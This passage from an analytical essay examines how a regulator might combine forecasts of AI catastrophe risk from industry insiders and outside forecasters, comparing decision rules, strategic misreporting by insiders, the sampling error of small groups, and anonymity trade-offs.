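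Suppose each pool gives a false alarm 20% of the time when action isn't justified, and misses the danger 20% of the time when it is. Suppose also that their errors are independent. If the regulator acts only when both pools signal danger, false alarms fall to 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but misses rise to 36% (1 − 0.8²) because a miss by either pool prevents action. If the regulator acts when either pool signals danger, false alarms rise to 36% and misses fall to 4%.

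The calculation for the review assumes that the regulator follows the pools when they agree about the trigger and orders a review when they don't, and that the review is right 80% of the time. The last column uses a correlation of 0.5 between the pools' errors, which may be closer to the truth because the two groups read much of the same evidence.

| Rule | False alarms and misses, independent errors | False alarms and misses, correlated errors |
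|---|---|---|
| Both pools must reach the trigger | 4% and 36% | 12% and 28% |
| Either pool is enough | 36% and 4% | 28% and 12% |
| Outsiders decide | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% |
| Disagreement starts a review | 10.4% and 10.4% | 15.2% and 15.2% |

The review looks best, but it takes time, and the regulator would need one in 32% of cases if errors were independent. If the review were no more accurate than a coin toss, the regulator would make as many mistakes as it would by following the outsiders alone.

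The choice between the first two rules depends on how bad each mistake is and how likely it is that action is justified. Moving from "both" to "either" raises the false-alarm rate by 32 percentage points when action isn't justified and lowers the miss rate by 32 points when it is. If there is a one-in-five chance that action is justified, "either" is better when a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

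These figures assume honest forecasts. If the regulator acts only when both pools' medians are above its threshold, insiders who oppose the requirements can veto them by always reporting 0.1%, so the regulator misses every danger. Three of the panel's five insiders are enough to control the insiders' median, so they could block action even if the outsiders' median were 30%. In a single pool of 20, those three would have far less influence. If one median above the threshold is enough, insiders who want stricter rules can force action every time by reporting 30%.

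The "both" rule stops insiders from triggering action alone by overstating the risk. Under the "either" rule, insiders who understate the risk can't overrule the outsiders. If the insiders always report 0.1%, the outsiders decide alone, with their usual 20% rates of false alarms and misses. A regulator that expects insiders to understate the risk should therefore prefer "either", which also lets it act on an insider warning when the outsiders miss the danger. If the regulator can't tell which way the insiders lean, letting the outsiders decide is safer, provided they submit their forecasts before seeing the insiders'.

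Insiders can also exploit the review by reporting an extreme number to delay action. The regulator should set a deadline and announce in advance what it will do if the review doesn't resolve the disagreement, for example that it will use the outsiders' forecast. It can't count on the two sides agreeing, since eight weeks of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts in the adversarial collaboration.

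The size of the gap between the two groups' forecasts also doesn't show whether they disagree about the trigger for action. With a 5% trigger, medians of 4.9% and 5.1% fall on opposite sides even though they are practically the same forecast, while medians of 6% and 40% are both above it. A review is most useful when the medians are far apart and on opposite sides of the trigger.

### Small groups and anonymity

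Separate reporting makes the insiders' figure depend on very few people. For roughly bell-shaped data, the standard error of a median is about 1.25 standard deviations divided by the square root of the group's size, or 0.28 standard deviations for 20 people. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, as in the earlier example, and the median among all staff at frontier companies is 5%, 95% of random samples of 20 would have a median between about 1.4% and 18%. For 319 outsiders with the same true median, the range would be 3.6% to 6.9%.

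Sampling error alone can put the insiders' median on the wrong side of a trigger. If the true median among staff were 8%, a random sample of 20 would have a median below 5% about 23% of the time. Real panels don't sample at random, so the uncertainty is larger. If an organiser publishes the insiders' median without this range, readers may read meaning into a gap that may disappear in the next survey.

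Employers may also be able to identify individual forecasts. In the table for the regulator's panel, the insiders' median of 6% and quartiles of 5% and 7% are each one person's exact answer. An employer that knows who is on the panel and what some of them think may be able to guess the others' forecasts.

Publishing the insiders' mean after each of several surveys can reveal one person's forecast. Suppose 19 insiders have a mean forecast of 5%. If one more insider joins, the others keep their forecasts, and the mean rises to 6.25%, then the newcomer's forecast must be 20 × 6.25% − 19 × 5%, or 30%. Employees who know that their managers could do this calculation may give a safer answer or refuse to take part.

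The organiser can reduce the risk by combining insiders from several companies, rounding the figures and withholding results for very small groups, but each measure makes the table less useful. Combining companies hides whether one company's staff are unusually worried, and a rule against publishing results for groups of fewer than ten would remove the insiders' figure from the regulator's panel.

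Anonymity protects employees from their employers, but it also protects anyone who misreports. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another coin-jar experiment, Deck and Tracy studied advisers with reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make self-serving advice worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Anonymous insiders on a panel have no clients or public reputation to lose. If an organiser labels the group but hides its members' names, the disclosure could lead insiders to exaggerate, and concern for their reputations would not restrain them.

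The organiser could partly solve this by privately checking each insider's identity and employer, recording their forecasts under a permanent code name, and publishing their scores as questions resolve. This would hold insiders to account for benchmark forecasts without exposing them to their managers, as long as the published record is not detailed enough to identify them. It would not discourage a false forecast of catastrophe by 2050.
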